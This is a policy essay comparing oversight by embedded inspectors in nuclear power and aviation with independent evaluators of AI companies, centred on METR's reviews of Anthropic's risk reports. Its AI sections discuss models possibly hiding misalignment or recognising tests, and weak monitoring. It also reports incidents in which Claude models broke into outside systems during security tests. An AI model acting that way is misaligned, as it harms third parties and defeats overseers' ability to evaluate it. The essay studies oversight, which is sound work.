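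The replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, combines indicators with inspection. Plants report figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and each figure is rated green, white, yellow or red. For unplanned shutdowns, the rating is white above 3 per 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a year), yellow above 6 and red above 25. Problems that inspectors find are also rated by colour, according to how much they add to the risk of an accident. A published table then sets the response, which ranges from routine inspection to an order to stop operating.

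A bad indicator in this system mostly leads to more inspection instead of an automatic penalty, much like a test score that triggers a review. Even so, some in the industry worried that counting manual shutdowns would make operators hesitate to stop a reactor when they should. The indicators also give officials little help in deciding which plant to visit first, because nearly all the results are acceptable. GAO found in 2006 that less than 1% of more than 30,000 indicator reports had been outside the acceptable range, though the plants may really have been that safe.

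The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had good indicators while acid was eating through the lid of its reactor vessel. None of the indicators measured corrosion there. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked nozzle. When workers discovered the damage in March 2002, the acid had dissolved more than six inches of steel, leaving a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold back water at very high pressure.

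Inspectors had also missed it. They knew that boric acid was collecting on the lid and that rust was clogging air filters elsewhere in the building, but they didn't recognise what these signs meant together. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year so that its nozzles could be inspected. The agency instead let the plant run until mid-February. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision. The owner had also given the agency false information about past inspections.

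Davis-Besse was therefore a failure of measurement, expertise and willingness to act. The NRC responded by keeping the indicators, adding reviews of safety culture to its oversight, and training inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion.

Much of the NRC's knowledge comes from resident inspectors, who work at a plant every day, with at least two at most sites. They can walk into a control room unannounced, read the previous night's maintenance reports and ask workers about them. The NRC generally moves inspectors after seven years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. Inspectors who are at a plant every day can notice a gradual change, but they can also get used to it, as those at Davis-Besse did.

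The nuclear industry has a second system of supervision by judgment, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which operators founded in 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at each plant and rates it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shares them among the companies' chief executives, and the industry's property insurer uses them in setting premiums. Because operators share the cost of a major accident, each has reason to want honest ratings of the others.

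The record since 1980 is encouraging. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But regulation, equipment and training all improved at once, so nobody can say how much of the fall peer ratings caused. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the limits of these ratings. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. Confidential criticism from peers was more effective after the regulator had closed the plant.

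### Aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new aircraft design but delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. These employees know the aircraft better than officials do, and the agency could not afford to hire enough engineers to replace them. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

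Boeing had added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. One aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019 after the sensor readings went wrong, killing 346 people in total. A 2020 House committee report found that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without fully informing the FAA's certification staff.

The company had assumed pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten, and he described the result as catastrophic. According to the committee, four of the employees meant to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the agency never heard of it. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents in that role said they faced potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about consequences if they reported it.

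The FAA's own judgment also failed. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. Congress later gave the FAA more control over which employees could act for it and protected them better from interference.

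The FAA tried a different remedy after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Workers had left out four bolts. The agency barred Boeing from making more than 38 of the aircraft a month, which reduced the reward for speed. Once the factory reached the limit, skipping a check to save an hour would no longer bring in another sale. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this kind of restriction on a competing activity when careful work is hard to measure.

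A production cap is also hard to game, because anyone can count finished aircraft. But Boeing produced fewer than the permitted 38 a month for most of the next year, because of a strike and its own quality problems, so the cap probably had little direct effect during those months. It mattered more when Boeing wanted to increase production, which required the FAA's approval. The FAA watched six indicators, including hours of rework and jobs done out of sequence, and sent inspectors to the factory before raising the limit to 42 in October 2025. Boeing could have improved those six figures while neglecting other work, but it also had to satisfy the inspectors.

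### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI has no equivalent of a CAMELS rating or a resident inspector's report. The nearest thing so far is a set of reviews in which METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, assessed Anthropic's reports about its own risks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims to support its conclusion that misalignment in the company's models was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report rates safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists, so much of the case depends on the claim that it doesn't.

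Anthropic supports that claim with four lines of evidence, including its experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. None is conclusive, so it matters whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a reviewer initially sees a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and each line of evidence divides the odds by three. If the four are independent, the probability falls to 0.3%. If they all depend on tests that the model can recognise, together they may be little stronger than a single line of evidence, which would leave the probability near 8%. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

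Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

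They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk while trusting one of the main safeguards too much.

A pass mark would have shown only that the risk was low. The reasons it was low matter more for the next decision, because a model's limited capability protects the public only until a more capable model arrives. If a law required officials to act on such a review, they could demand better monitoring before that model arrived.

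Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and say it relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none of them altered a conclusion.

An earlier review had a similar result. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. The evidence included a staff survey with too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An auditor who could only check Anthropic's documents would not have had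 that other evidence.

### What good judgment requires

The three industries suggest that officials need five things to supervise well: expertise, continuous access, the power to act early, frequent feedback from small failures, and review by outsiders. The table compares METR's position with that of the government evaluators whom the draft SAFE AI Act would place inside AI companies.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act |
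|---|---|---|
| Expert staff | Experienced, but few | Government would have to recruit them |
| Continuous access | Near-employee access for six people since October 2026, by agreement | Required by law |
| Power to act early | None | Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| Feedback from small failures | Depends on what the company finds and shares | Mandatory incident reports |
| Outside review | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact | Depends on what officials must publish |

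Expertise may be the hardest condition for a government to meet. According to the Carnegie Endowment study by Ziosi and others, AI companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge. Since working on the study, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined California's emergency services office. Such moves can bring knowledge into government as well as take it out. But a regulator that can't match the companies' salaries would struggle to keep people who could recognise warning signs in AI comparable to the rust in the air filters.

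Access improved quickly in 2026. 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) says that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic also provided computers and office space, and gave up its veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

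Six people can't read everything they have permission to see. In one search for incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Six people spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would need more than 60 years of full-time work. Anthropic used Claude to review them, and an outside team would also need automated tools. If the company supplied those tools, the team would have to test them before trusting the results.

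The draft Act goes furthest beyond current practice in the power it gives officials to act. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, while METR can only publish its view. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences, and SVB's 31 unresolved findings support that argument. But legal power isn't enough, since the Fed, the NRC and the FAA all had it when they delayed. A deadline could help, such as requiring officials to order a fix or publish a reason for waiting within 30 days of a serious finding.

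Another problem with the voluntary White House accord is that the first auditors may begin without a fixed standard to check against. According to the dates Stan reports, companies should hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for their safety controls.

### Learning from small failures

Supervisors improve when they can compare their judgments with what happens next. Suppose a nuclear plant averages either one unplanned shutdown a year or three. If an inspector sees two shutdowns in two years, the evidence favours the lower rate by about six to one. If the annual risk of catastrophe from an AI company is either 1% or 5%, ten years without a catastrophe would favour the lower figure by only 1.5 to one. An evaluator could be badly wrong about that risk for a whole career without finding out.

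Smaller AI failures offer more frequent feedback. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, so preparing for the review exposed the gap before METR had reached any conclusion. A larger search then found no other cases as serious.

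Someone also has to interpret such failures correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes that summer's incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Yet Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the company had told Congress the hacking was best understood as a result of the faulty setup, and later backed away from that account. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that the company could have handled this better. A company has good reason to prefer the explanation that points to the easiest fix, so an evaluator should see the transcripts as well as the company's summary.

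Outside review becomes harder as evaluators see more secrets. In November, METR published two documents based on much greater access than it had for the October review. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. For the other document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

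METR could say that the redactions existed and describe in general terms what they covered, but its readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust. Governments can reduce this problem by letting a second team with security clearance, an inspector general or a congressional committee see the full evidence. For a review in March, METR (2026) instead published an account of how two versions of its assessment differed. A similar account would also be useful when an official's conclusion changes after a meeting with the company.

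### The case that the precedents do not transfer

Amodei has cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the standards for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

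These objections are strong against METR as a substitute for a regulator but weaker against the draft SAFE AI Act, because a law can give evaluators permanent authority and public funding, and forbid them to own shares in the companies. Congress could also copy the NRC by requiring evaluators to move between companies every few years, though with so few leading developers each team might soon be back at its first company.

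A deeper objection is that the older industries became easier to judge over time. Most US power reactors are decades old and follow a few basic designs, and engineers understand how steel corrodes. Bank examiners can compare thousands of banks and have seen hundreds fail. AI evaluators have a handful of companies to compare and no catastrophe to learn from. Developers may replace a model before evaluators finish assessing it, and experience with the old model may not apply to the new one. An AI model, unlike a reactor, might also behave differently because it recognises an inspector.

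Even with their advantages, the older regulators made serious mistakes. If experienced inspectors could overlook signs of corrosion at Davis-Besse for years, new AI evaluators could miss much more. Opponents of discretion can reasonably argue that a crude rule officials always apply would be safer than judgments they aren't yet competent to make.

But much of embedded evaluators' work wouldn't require a judgment about catastrophe. In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei says they would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods. A competent inspector doesn't need a theory of misalignment to check whether a company monitors the systems it said it would monitor, or fixed a fault by the date it promised. Bank examiners and resident inspectors do similar work every day, so their experience is most useful for those tasks.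 Estimating how likely a new model is to cause a disaster is much harder, and officials should rely less on any one evaluator's estimate.
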